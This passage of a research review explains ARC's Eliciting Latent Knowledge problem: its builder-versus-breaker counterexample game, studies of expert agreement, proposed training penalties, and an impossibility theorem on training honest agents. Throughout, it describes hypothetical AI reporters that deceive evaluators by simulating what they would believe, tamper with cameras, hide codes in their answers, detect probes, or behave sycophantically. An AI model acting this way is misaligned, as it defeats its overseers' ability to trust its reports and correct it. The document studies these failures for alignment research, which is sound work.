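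Shah raised a second objection in a draft entry for his newsletter. In his view, the one basic reason to worry about any training method is that nobody can fully control what patterns of thought an algorithm learns or how they will behave in new circumstances. A breaker could apparently give this answer to every proposal and always win without learning anything about the strategy, which would make the game pointless.

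Christiano answered that this is not yet a story, because a story has to end with something bad happening. He would treat it as a starting point and try to fill in the details, such as what kind of model training produced. That model has to do well on the training data and also do something terrible later. If another model does even better on the training data, or training would find it more easily, the story fails. In the post itself, he suggests more specific versions of the general worry that an AI might deceive the people who evaluate it. For example, the AI might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody understands, and then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.

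Shah then added some detail. The developers train a model using some algorithm but fail to consider some circumstance. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every case they considered but fails in that circumstance, which then occurs. Shah couldn't name the circumstance, since the developers could think of anything he could. But nothing in the outline contradicts what anyone knows about the world, so it seemed to pass Christiano's test.

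Christiano said that he begins roughly here and would then ask what about the rule and the circumstance leads to disaster. He agreed that deciding when to stop takes discretion. To remove all discretion, the breaker would have to specify the whole network, perhaps a billion parameters, which nobody could do. So he lets himself ask for more detail on any point a limited number of times, then accepts the story if it still holds up. Sometimes he accepts a general argument that the missing details exist, for instance that a large enough network could certainly carry out some computation.

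Christiano's answer overcomes the universal objection, because a breaker who must say what the model learned, and why training would favour it, gives the builder something to attack. Shah accepted this but said he did not think he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions about when a story is concrete enough. He meant this as a remark about himself, not about the quality of the method, but it points to a difference from cryptography, where an outsider can read the definition of an efficient attacker and check whether a given program qualifies.

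The choice of standard also affects how much it means for a strategy to survive. Another commenter placed Christiano's method between two others. The first rejects a strategy only if failure is the most likely outcome, and the second rejects it if anyone can think of a logically and physically possible failure. The more loosely "plausible" is read, the closer Christiano's method comes to the second. Christiano didn't see a sharp line between the two. He was content for the most plausible remaining failure to become less and less plausible until it was obviously out of the question.

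### Do experts agree about research ideas?

If the rules leave so much to judgment, it matters whether different people would reach the same verdict. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured agreement on the related task of choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. This task has no answer key, so they used the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard.

An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Baig and colleagues then recruited 10 researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements with a partner. The study compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

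| Judgments | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as expected by chance, and discussion did not change this. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher was strongly confident after discussing the proposals, which happened in 65 of 353 comparisons. The 83% figure comes from fewer than 20 comparisons.

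These results give some support to ARC's preference for clear-cut cases, since agreement rose with the judge's confidence and with the size of the difference. But even for the 92 pairs in the final benchmark, which met both the confidence and the score requirements, Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree with the labels only 77% of the time. Players in ARC's game abandon a strategy after each verdict against it. If verdicts in the game were no more reliable than the benchmark's labels, five independent verdicts would all match another expert's only about 27% of the time (0.77^5).

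AI models did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time at its highest effort setting and 48% at its lowest, where chance is 50%. No other model was clearly distinguishable from chance. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals were swapped. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. On this evidence, ARC's players could not yet leave the judging to a model.

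A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, which matches the schedule of 90 minutes alone and 60 in discussion for every 15 proposals. A player in ARC's game may spend a day or two on one move, and can ask the other player to explain.

How much of the result carries over to counterexamples depends on why the researchers disagreed. In the recorded discussions, Baig and colleagues traced 17% of disagreements to someone misreading the proposal and another 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. A longer conversation should clear up many of these. A further 21% arose because the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Such differences hardly matter for a counterexample, since the breaker doesn't have to show that one failure is more important than another.

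The largest identified group, at 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AIs would behave. ARC's worst-case rule removes part of this problem, because the players need to agree only that a predictor *could* work in a certain way. But they still have to rely on the same kind of expectations that divided the researchers when the builder argues that training would find the direct translator, or when they decide whether a story has enough detail.

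Experiments can settle some disagreements of this kind. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design a series of machine learning experiments when they see the result of each before choosing the next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same scores as the best human experts with less than half the computation. The tasks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison with the 60% on proposals, but Sherburn could measure success without asking experts to agree on it. Players who judge a counterexample on paper have no such score, but one could test their reliability by giving the same strategies and counterexamples to several separate groups and counting how often the groups name the same winner.

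## The proposals ARC tried and the counterexamples that defeated them

The first round ended with two reporters that give the same answer to every training question. An obvious fix is to find questions that they answer differently and that somebody can answer correctly. Christiano and colleagues try three ways of getting such data. When all three fail, they turn to penalties based on how the reporter works internally.

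### Better training data

The builder first suggests that a trusted person run the SmartVault by hand and try to fool the people watching the footage. The operator, not the observers, then labels the data. Suppose the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person might think of, and the operator thinks of three and builds a plan around one of them. An observer who also thinks of three at random will miss the right one 97% of the time and, finding no sign of the other three, conclude that nothing happened. A reporter that simulates the observer makes the same mistakes, and training now penalises it for them. The direct translator gets these cases right unless the plan fooled the predictor too.

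The breaker answers with a better simulator. The observer missed vulnerability 9 but would have understood it at once if the operator had explained it, so the idea is already in the human Bayes net. A reporter could check all 100 vulnerabilities or, more generally, do the best inference it can in that net. This inference can't be perfect. If the operator encrypts a message, for example, working out the text from the footage could take exponentially long. But the reporter only has to recognise whatever the predictor recognised, since the direct translator fails on everything else as well. The two reporters therefore do equally well on the training data again. Their answers differ later, when the AI finds an attack based on something no human net contains, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts memory under harmless-looking conditions. The breaker wins this round fairly clearly, provided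 that the reporter has enough compute for this much inference.

Next, the builder expands the human net. AI assistants help people run experiments, test hypotheses and learn new concepts, and the operator uses the new knowledge to make plans that the old net could not explain. Christiano and colleagues generously assume that methods for training such assistants work and that the assistants honestly report what they find.

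The breaker instead objects that the assistants' science could take too many resources. Gradient descent can improve a predictor without anyone understanding the changes, while the assistants have to produce knowledge that people can follow. ARC's example is a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might need far more compute to train. A competitive solution can't spend unlimited resources on science, so the breaker proposes a reporter that simulates the best human understanding available within the budget.

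This win depends on the competitiveness rule and on who has the burden of proof. Nobody has shown that science must require more resources than gradient descent. A builder could win by showing that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can learn, but ARC doesn't see how to show this.

Developers could also improve the labels by giving people more evidence. They could install extra sensors whose readings the predictor never has to forecast, and show those readings only to the labelers. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes a human simulator that works out where the extra sensors probably are, predicts their readings too, and reports what a person would conclude from all of them. Developers could also ask an AI to find a short experiment that exposes tampering, and distrust the room if one exists. But an AI can fake signs of tampering in a normal room. Suppose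 that undoing 10N + 100 steps of tampering takes N steps. An AI that tampers for 2,100 steps leaves a room that takes 200 steps to expose, while faking the evidence from scratch in a normal room might take only a little over 100. The thoroughly corrupted room would then look safer than the normal one. ARC claims only that such cases are possible.

Other proposals train the reporter on a series of increasingly careful human judgments, in the hope that it will extrapolate to the truth. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the reporter might instead learn to simulate an evaluator slightly better than any in the data, and a good enough plan could still fool that evaluator. Tagging each judgment with its level of care would help, but the reporter might then learn how the developers produced the data, and nobody knows how it would respond to a tag they could never have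 produced. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* applies a similar idea to language models, asking them in deployment to meet the standard of an ideal evaluator. ARC's counterexample applies to it in theory, but doesn't show how often current models would fail this way.

### Ontology mismatch

The builder's third data strategy is imitative generalization, the target of Christiano's story about simulated atoms. It uses optimisation to search for the changes to the human net that most improve people's predictions, so the slowness of science no longer matters. The builder hopes the search will add facts about transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged.

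In the worst case, as in that story, the net that predicts best has no such nodes, and people who adopted it could label only the footage. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. The names might also stay the same while their meanings change, which could be worse if nobody notices. ARC's researchers think a clean mismatch, such as one between atoms and solid objects, is unlikely. An AI might instead forecast politics from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. The researchers worry most about messy cases, where people would hardly recognise the AI's concepts as concepts.

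ARC doesn't think a mismatch makes the problem hopeless. Suppose aliens gave us the code of a simulation that contains us, along with a program that turns it into video. We might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the code ourselves, but only a few to match it to familiar objects, because the right match could be obvious once somebody found it. But ARC wants a description of how people would recognise the right match for *any* net, and nobody has one. Without it, a search for a reporter that fits the labels can still find the human simulator, so the builder still faces the original problem.

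Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a condition under which one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X1 and X2, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable has to account for all the dependence between X1 and X2. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's exactly when each observation alone is enough to determine hers. The colour of a bicycle roughly meets this condition, since almost any small patch of a photograph of the bicycle reveals it. The condition is necessary because Bob could use either X1 or X2 itself as his hidden variable, so Alice's must be a function of each.

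If the two observations are stretches of camera footage, and the diamond has been stolen and a fake fools the camera, neither stretch shows whether the diamond is there. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the case that matters most. Even when a translation exists, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

Wentworth and Lorell point out that current neural networks appear to represent many human concepts, and that different networks largely converge on similar representations. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) relies on a linear map from a model's concepts to human ones, and cites experiments that found human concepts represented linearly. This evidence makes a severe mismatch between a model's concepts and human ones less likely in today's models, but the builder's proposal still fails, because ARC's rule requires only that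 the mismatch be possible.

### Penalising complexity

If better data always leaves a tie, the builder can change how training breaks it by adding a weighted penalty to the reporter error that training minimises. Of two reporters with equal error, training then favours the one with the smaller penalty. The builder needs a measurable property on which the human simulator always does worse. The general theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* doesn't settle whether such a property exists, because it covers only training strategies that depend on behaviour alone.

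The simplest proposal is to penalize complex reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. A direct translator trained to answer a single question would need only a few entries. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. As it goes from representing people as molecules to atoms to fields, the entry for "how many people are in the room" gets longer while the human model stays the same size, so the dictionary eventually becomes more complex than the human model.

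An appendix to the 2021 paper works this out in the Game of Life, a simulated world with very simple rules. It is the closest ARC comes to a fully specified counterexample, and it fixes the following:

- **The world.** This is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step.
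- **The observations.** People see only the total number of live cells in areas of 1,000 by 1,000 cells.
- **The predictor.** It assigns probabilities to entire histories of the grid, discards those that contradict the observations, and rescales the rest.
- **The people.** They know nothing about cells and think in seven types of object. One type, D, has size 5 and moves diagonally, and regions of confusing activity emit one on 2% of steps.
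- **The questions.** Each one asks how likely it is that a certain place contains a certain object at a certain time.

ARC writes both reporters as short programs. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that corresponds to the object and adds up the probabilities of all histories in which that pattern is in the right place at the right time. The human simulator computes what people would observe in each history, runs their inference on those observations, and averages the answers.

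Which program is simpler depends on the size of the objects. The direct translator stores every cell of each pattern, and ARC assumes that the human rules grow more slowly than that. Suppose the human rules take 10,000 bits and the direct translator needs one bit per cell (invented numbers). The largest of the five named patterns in ARC's table has 13 cells, so storing all five takes at most 65 bits, and the direct translator is much simpler. If each pattern had 10,000 cells, the direct translator would need 50,000 bits, and the penalty would favour the human simulator. A similar argument applies to computation time, since finding a pattern means checking each of its cells. A builder might reply that a large pattern can have a short description if it repeats itself, but the breaker can choose patterns that don't repeat.

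The example has no training data, network architecture or learning algorithm, and it doesn't define the functions that give the starting probabilities for the predictor and the people. In the printed code, the routine for human inference also mistakenly starts from the predictor's probabilities instead of the human ones. This is easy to correct and doesn't affect the argument, but it suggests that nobody ran the program. The appendix specifies the two reporters precisely, but not the process that chooses between them. That is enough to defeat complexity penalties, because the breaker only has to show that the wrong program can be the simpler one.

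### Penalising computation time

A penalty on computation time looks vulnerable to the same attack. It favors the direct translator when the translator only has to look up a few nodes, because the human simulator runs inference in the whole human net to answer a single question. But in a predictor with 10^13 nodes, the translator could have to look up a great many nodes to answer almost any question. If the simulator's computation time were fixed, the penalty would again favor the simulator once the predictor was large enough.

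But the amount of computation the simulator needs is no longer fixed, because the builder can retain the clever operator's data, which ruled out any simulator that merely copies a casual observer. The surviving simulator does the best inference it can, and this takes more computation as the plans get harder to see through. The direct translator avoids most of that computation because it can reuse the inference the predictor has already done to make its forecast.

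The outcome now depends on which questions are in the training data. Easy questions don't help the builder, because a simulator can answer them correctly with little computation. An encrypted message doesn't help either, since neither reporter can decrypt it. The builder needs questions whose answers the predictor has effectively computed already, but which would take a lot of computation to answer again in the human net. As an invented example, suppose the direct translator uses 1,000 units of computation on every question, while the simulator uses 100 on an easy one and 50,000 on a hard one. The simulator then uses more computation on average once about 2% of the questions are hard.

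Nobody knows how to build such a dataset, or whether the simulator could save time by some trick other than honest translation. But the breaker hasn't shown that the dataset is impossible, so it seems fairer to call this round unfinished than a win for the breaker. Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample offers "much more hope" than the earlier ones and leave the dataset as an open problem.

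ARC also tries a variation that relies on the predictor forecasting the footage last, after it has inferred the events the footage will show. The builder penalizes the reporter for its own computation plus all the computation behind the parts of the predictor it reads. Suppose a robber puts a fake picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the picture tears an hour later. The direct translator can answer "the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has also inferred whether the picture will tear, because that determines what people will believe.

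The breaker now has the robber tamper with the camera first, so well that nobody will ever notice, and only then decide whether to steal the diamond. What people will believe is therefore settled before the diamond's fate is. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be safe or people will think it is. That either/or claim is never harder to establish than the diamond's safety alone, but the answer is wrong exactly when the tampering hides a theft.

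The counterexample is specific and convincing, but its bad reporter is no longer a pure human simulator. It still looks for evidence that the diamond is really there, so part of it may translate honestly. ARC hopes to separate that part from the shortcuts. People would learn, with AI help, to do well under the same penalty, and ARC would then use only the translation. Christiano and colleagues think there is a less than 50% chance of improving the penalties enough to force bad reporters into this form.

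### Memorising the predictor

A direct translator should work with only one predictor. It might decide whether there is a diamond by checking that nodes 38 and 187 are equal, which would produce gibberish in a network that used those nodes for something else. The human simulator reads only the footage and the actions, so it would work with any predictor that represents these in the same way. The builder therefore penalises reporters that are compatible with many predictors. This penalty also has a more natural motivation. You can learn a lot about a language from a good dictionary, and the direct translator's parameters could similarly help describe the predictor, so the two together might be simpler than they look.

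A human simulator can get around this by memorising the predictor. Before answering, it checks a few random spots in the network. If they match what it memorised, it simulates a person, and otherwise it outputs nonsense. This makes it work with only one predictor and takes hardly any extra computation.

Memorising a large predictor normally takes many parameters, which the complexity penalty would penalise. But a predictor can be enormous and still have a short description, as when it applies the same physical laws to every atom. The Game of Life, for example, has three rules for any number of cells. The builder can partly answer this by pointing out that a good predictor must also encode the world's starting state, including all its information about human psychology. ARC doubts that this would make the strategy work but says the question isn't completely settled.

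### Checking for consistency

The last penalty compares answers across many inputs. A human simulator generates a plausible story for each piece of footage separately, and the stories may contradict one another.

ARC's worked example involves an action, X, that looks harmless but is a first step towards tampering with the camera. The predictor correctly assigns tampering a 49% chance after X, while people would put it at 1%. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber. The diamond will therefore look safe about half the time, although people would expect about 2%. When it looks safe, people consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, so the human simulator assigns them equal probability too.

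| Reported after action X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond successfully defended | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |

(The paper gives 0.5% for the human simulator's "both", but that is the rate among cases where the diamond looks safe, which are only half of all cases.) In the human simulator's answers, tampering and a successful defence almost never occur together, because either one is enough to explain the footage. A human checker can't detect the problem from any single answer, but over many inputs the rarity of the combination is evidence that the reporter is reasoning backwards from the footage, and training can penalise that.

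ARC compares this with a result about interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. A lone prover can work out the most convincing reply to each question using a limited amount of memory, which restricts the claims the verifier can check. If the verifier questions two provers who can't communicate, neither knows what the other was asked. To defend a false claim, they would need answers that stay convincing under every combination of questions, and in general they couldn't find such answers even in exponential time. Honesty is therefore the best strategy for a much larger class of problems than with a single prover.

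Separate runs of the reporter are similar, since each run answers without information about which other inputs the checker will examine. But the theorem doesn't apply to ELK. In the proof system, mathematicians can design questions that will probably catch any pair of lying provers. ELK's questions come from whatever people know about the world, and nobody has shown that they would catch every false story. ARC suspects that some false story will always pass the consistency checks. People need assumptions beyond consistency to work out what is true, such as the assumption that a simple model that has worked before will keep working.

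A false story helps the breaker only if the reporter can find it with little computation. To cheat in the example, a human simulator would start with its usual answers, look for suspicious correlations, and adjust the answers until the correlations disappeared. This requires determining whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will look safe after X. The obvious method is to run the predictor many times, which would take a great deal of computation.

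The breaker suggests using a model that is slightly better than the human one instead. In ARC's example, the human net has size N, this intermediate model has size 2N, and the predictor has size 10^12 × N. If computation is proportional to size, a million runs of the intermediate model would take 500,000 times less computation than one run of the predictor. The bad reporter could then correct its correlations and still use less computation than honest translation.

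This assumes that the intermediate model finds the same human errors that the checks would expose. ARC has not written out the checks or the cheating algorithm in full, and says it would have to do so to be sure that the strategy fails. Christiano and colleagues call the general argument "very far from watertight". The breaker has at most a plausible attack against a builder who hasn't yet named a specific set of checks.

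ARC was most excited by the approach of examining *why* the answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers fit together because the predictor contains a matching structure, while a human simulator's fit together because it searches for stories that fit. ARC returned to the idea in *Finding gliders in the game of life*, which describes two sensors, A and B, where B often fires 100 steps after A. If the sensors were independent, this would happen on 0.0001% of steps, but it happens on 0.01%. The explanation is a glider, a pattern of five live cells that travels from one sensor to the other. ARC at first hoped that the simplest explanation would include the gliders and leave out rarer causes. It later concluded that choosing the simplest explanation works better than its other penalties but doesn't always work, and moved on to looking for *any* explanation of the usual pattern that fails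 to cover a new case.

### What outsiders proposed

In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for new strategies. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. To win one of these, a proposal had to survive all the counterexamples ARC had already listed. The table includes prizewinners and honourable mentions.

| Proposal | Why it might work | Counterexample |
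|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | A human simulator says the same thing about a real diamond and a perfect fake | The reporter uses the internal state as a random number to choose among stories that fit the footage |
| Penalise reporters that are easy to turn into models of human behaviour | A human simulator contains such a model | The reporter contains a scrambled version that is hard to reuse |
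| Reward answers that help another AI | The truth is useful information | The reporter hides a code in its answers |
| Require similar answers for similar internal states | A human simulator changes its answer abruptly once tampering is too fast to see | The predictor stores sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change with a large effect |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The reporter can no longer reconstruct the footage | The compressor simulates a person and stores only that person's beliefs |
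| Use the reporter to change one fact in the predictor, then check the consequences | A false translation should give implausible results | The reporter recognises the change as a signal and acts out the requested scenario |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Each small update should preserve honesty | The predictor gains a second way of thinking, and simulating a person is the cheapest way to cover it |

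In the second row, the breaker uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling a program so that it still works but reveals almost nothing about how. Many researchers think this is possible, and it would make a human simulator useless for any other task. ARC adds that simpler scrambling would be enough to defeat the proposals it received.

ARC considers some of the counterexamples stronger than others. A reporter can nearly always hide a code in the wording of its answers, so proposals that failed this way got only an honourable mention. Some entrants prevented this by restricting the answers to a few options and checking them for consistency. The reporter would then have to hide its code efficiently in facts that people can't verify, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC calls this a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to proposals that only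 such a code could defeat. It also doubts that the perfect compressor in the fifth row is always feasible to compute.

### Attacks without a general theorem

These rounds resemble a series of attacks on ciphers. Breaking a cipher shows that it is insecure, and the same method may break close relatives, but a different design needs a new analysis. ARC's counterexamples also defeat whole families of proposals. The larger predictor, for instance, defeats nearly every ordinary complexity penalty, but neither it nor the other counterexamples prove that the next proposal will fail.

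Several of the counterexamples share a form that could be stated as a small theorem. If the human model is fixed, and the direct translator's penalty grows without limit as the predictor grows while the human simulator's stays below some fixed number, then the human simulator has the lower penalty for every large enough predictor. This covers penalties that nobody has proposed yet, but it is almost true by definition. The hard part is showing that a particular penalty meets both conditions, and for penalties on computation time and inconsistency, ARC could not firmly establish that the simulator's penalty stays bounded.

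Christiano and colleagues drew a fairly optimistic conclusion from these rounds. They had first thought that the core difficulty was finding *any* training objective that favors the direct translator. By the end, several of their penalties seemed able to handle the simplest form of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure that the problem had a fundamental obstacle. A cryptographer would find this hard to interpret, because repeated breaks with different causes could mean that the designs are improving or that the designers have not yet found the reason all the designs fail.

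## From one counterexample to an impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), by Friedl, Ward, Rapoport and colleagues, proves that one family of designs fails by formalizing the breaker's first move. In the first round of the game, the human simulator scored better than the direct translator if the labels contained mistakes, and tied with it if they didn't. The paper proves a theorem for each case. Friedl and colleagues first had to define several things that the game leaves to the players' judgment, including what the model believes and what counts as an honest answer.

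### The environment as a diagram

The definitions use causal influence diagrams, which extend Bayes nets to situations where somebody makes a choice. The nodes come in three kinds:

- **Chance nodes** work as they do in an ordinary Bayes net.
- **Decision nodes** come without probabilities, because an agent chooses their values. The arrows into a decision node show what the agent can see when it chooses.
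- **Utility nodes** give the agent's score.

A policy gives the probability of each decision, given what the agent sees. Once a policy has filled in the decision nodes, the diagram is a complete Bayes net, so every event in it has a definite probability, which was not true of the stories in ARC's game.

In the paper's main example, an AI reviews code. Y is whether a snippet is correct, D is the AI's answer, and E is the verdict of a human engineer who evaluates the answer. The utility U is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise.

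The diagram is causal, so it also shows what happens when someone changes part of the environment from outside. Replacing the probabilities at some of the nodes gives a new version of the environment, which the paper calls a distribution. For example, students might write the snippets in one distribution, while attackers who hide bugs in them might write them in another. The developers can train only on some set of distributions, S.

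A training strategy has three parts. The objective U may depend only on variables the developers can observe. A sampling procedure picks distributions from S and policies for the agent to try, and records the results in a dataset. An algorithm then uses this dataset to turn an initial agent into a trained one.

The paper defines an agent as a function that supplies a policy for every distribution, so two networks that behave alike under every distribution count as the same agent, even if they work differently inside. An agent is robustly capable on S if its policy is optimal for U under every distribution in S. Training rarely produces such an agent in practice.

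### Truthful answers and honest answers

An answer D = y is truthful if Y really is y. Honesty depends on what the agent believes, so the agent gets a causal influence diagram of its own, which may differ from the true one. Write P_A for the probabilities in the agent's diagram and o for what the agent observes. The answer y is honest if

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′.

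An honest agent reports its best guess. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes relay a wrong offside call, and that call is honest but not truthful. A referee who overrules a correct call because of a mistaken belief that the linesmen have taken bribes is also being honest.

Developers can't reward honesty directly, because they can't see what the agent believes, but they can reward true answers to questions they can check. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers and true answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. Their proof builds on Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent with low regret under a wide range of changes to its environment must have a nearly correct model of that environment, with errors at most proportional to the regret. Regret is the expected score an agent loses by not following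 the best policy. When the observations settle the question, the true model gives the right answer a probability of 1. If the agent's probability is off by at most 0.2, it still gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.8, so its best guess is correct.

This replaces ARC's informal test of whether a model knows that its answer is wrong. The theorem lets us infer the agent's beliefs from its abilities without looking inside the network. But it doesn't provide a way to measure a particular network's beliefs, and it covers only questions that the agent's observations settle completely.

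Defining honesty as a best guess also means that a SmartVault reporter is honest if it thinks there is a 49% chance of tampering and answers "no tampering", although the owner would badly want to know about the 49%. Friedl and colleagues chose single answers because these are conceptually simpler and because language models usually make plain assertions.

Economists already know ways to give people an incentive to report honestly. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. This works because the winner receives the object. A deployed AI model may get no reward for any answer, so ELK needs training that leaves the model honest after the rewards stop.

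### Two code reviewers with the same score

Suppose the developers train the code reviewer on 1,000 snippets, and the engineer judges every one correctly. The reviewer later sees 200 snippets from attackers, and the engineer is wrong about 150 of them (all numbers are invented). One possible agent reports whether the code is correct, and for simplicity it always knows. Another reports what the engineer would say. The paper calls the second an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be human.

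| Agent | Matches the engineer in training | Matches the engineer later | Right about the code later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 1,000 of 1,000 | 50 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Evaluation simulator | 1,000 of 1,000 | 200 of 200 | 50 of 200 |

The training data cannot separate the two agents. Adding the attackers' snippets to the data with the engineer's labels would make things worse, because the simulator would then score 1,200 and the honest agent 1,050.

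### The proofs

The general result behind the example is Lemma 1, which compares two objectives, U and V. Training is ambiguous between them if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every distribution in S. V substantially diverges from U if, under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for V does very badly on U. The lemma covers a training strategy that may output any agent that is robustly capable on S. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V, the strategy may output an agent that pursues V on new distributions. The proof has four steps:

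1. Take an agent G whose policy is optimal for V under every distribution, inside S and outside it.
2. Under the distributions in S, the same policies are optimal for both objectives, so G is optimal for U there as well.
3. G is therefore robustly capable on S, and the strategy may output it.
4. Because V diverges from U, G does very badly on U under some distribution outside S.

Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to ELK. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes on S but makes some under another distribution, and that the strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents. The strategy may then output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof uses two utility functions. U rewards the most probable value of Y given what the agent sees, and V rewards agreement with the evaluator, D = E. On S, the most probable value of Y is also the evaluator's most probable verdict,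 so the same policies are optimal for U and V. Under the other distribution, the two differ on at least one question, where the honest answer is right only under U and the simulator's answer is right only under V.

The printed proof leaves a gap here. Substantial divergence requires the simulator to do *very* badly, but if the engineer misjudges only one snippet in 1,000, the simulator's average score under U falls by only about 0.001. The gap is easy to fill by choosing a distribution in which such snippets are common, as the framework allows. That is also the relevant distribution for the SmartVault, because the planner's search favours plans that fool people.

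Theorem 5.1 deals with an evaluator who does make mistakes during training, provided the mistakes are learnable. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent sees, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose the training data contain 100 faulty snippets that all look alike to the agent, and the engineer passes some of them as correct:

| Faulty snippets the engineer passes | Score for answering "faulty" | Score for answering "correct" |
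|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 of 100 | 40 | 60 |

In the first row, honesty is still optimal even though the engineer is wrong 40 times. In the second, every optimal agent calls the faulty code correct. The theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, *every* robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. An optimal agent gives the evaluator's most probable verdict because that maximizes its score. A capable agent also has an accurate model of the world, so it believes the code is faulty even as it calls it correct.

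This corrects a detail in the original argument. Christiano and colleagues wrote that any human mistake would favour the human simulator. That is true only when the simulator can reproduce the mistake. If the engineer makes mistakes at random and the agent can't tell when, the agent earns no more by predicting the engineer than by telling the truth.

The last step in the proof of Theorem 5.1 relies on Richens and Everitt's result, so the theorem requires the same conditions. For instance, the agent's answers may affect its score directly, but not anything else that affects the score. An agent with a mistaken model could also give the engineer's wrong answer and believe it, which would make the answer honest. Theorem 5.2 doesn't need these conditions.

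### How likely is the simulator?

Theorem 5.2 doesn't give a probability that training will produce the simulator. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the same situation without the mathematics. It says that if the questioner never mislabels anything, the AI has no reason to tell the truth rather than say what the questioner believes, and its choice might as well be random. Christiano doesn't estimate probabilities for the failures in the Alignment Research Center's list of counterexamples either.

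The definition of "indifferent" already contains much of the theorem's conclusion. The paper calls a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, the algorithm may output either. Once the proof has shown that the simulator gets a perfect training score, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The condition is also very broad. Even the reporter that switches to "banana" gets a perfect score, and ordinary training is surely not indifferent to that one. A breaker who wants to use the theorem against a real strategy should claim only that the developers have no grounds to expect the honest agent rather than the simulator. That is enough for the proof, and it is the claim that ARC's builder could not refute in the first round.

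The abstract says that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty, which is a stronger claim than Theorem 5.2. An algorithm could look only at behaviour and still favour some agents because of the network it starts from or the way it searches. If developers could show that it always favoured honest agents, their strategy would not be indifferent, and the theorem would not apply to it.

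Neural networks do have such preferences. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reviews experiments in which networks learned simpler functions earlier in training, and others in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels avoided some of the weaker models' errors. An agent that was optimal in training would have copied every error it could predict, so Theorem 5.1's guarantee need not hold for models that fall short of the optimum. Neither effect reliably helps the builder, though, because the strong models still copied other errors, and the human simulator can be the simpler reporter when the predictor is large.

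The same paper reports an experiment in which the outcome depended on chance. A language model was trained to check one-digit sums, with a reward that was sometimes higher for agreeing with a user's wrong answer than for correcting it. Each prompt carried a label stating how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time the label described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a setting the model had never seen in training. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. That average covers nine runs that differed only in their random seed, of which six learned to follow the label and three stayed sycophantic.

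This shows that one training strategy can produce models that generalise differently, but it isn't a clean instance of Theorem 5.2. The theorem compares agents that are equally good in training, and the three sycophantic models seem never to have learned to use the label.

### Ways around the theorem

A builder can escape Theorem 5.2 by making training favour the honest agent. ARC's penalties on bad reporters were meant to do this, and the theorem neither supports nor refutes them. Training could also use information from inside the network, and Friedl and colleagues propose future work in which interpretability methods provide some of the feedback. The framework doesn't account for how much computation a solution needs, so it can't represent ARC's requirement that a solution be competitive.

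The theorem also assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which rules out ontology mismatch. This assumption would seriously weaken a positive result, but it strengthens an impossibility result, because the theorem shows that the two agents can tie even in the easy case where the model's concepts match human ones. It does limit the definition of honesty, since it is unclear what an honest answer would be if the question were about something missing from the model's picture of the world.

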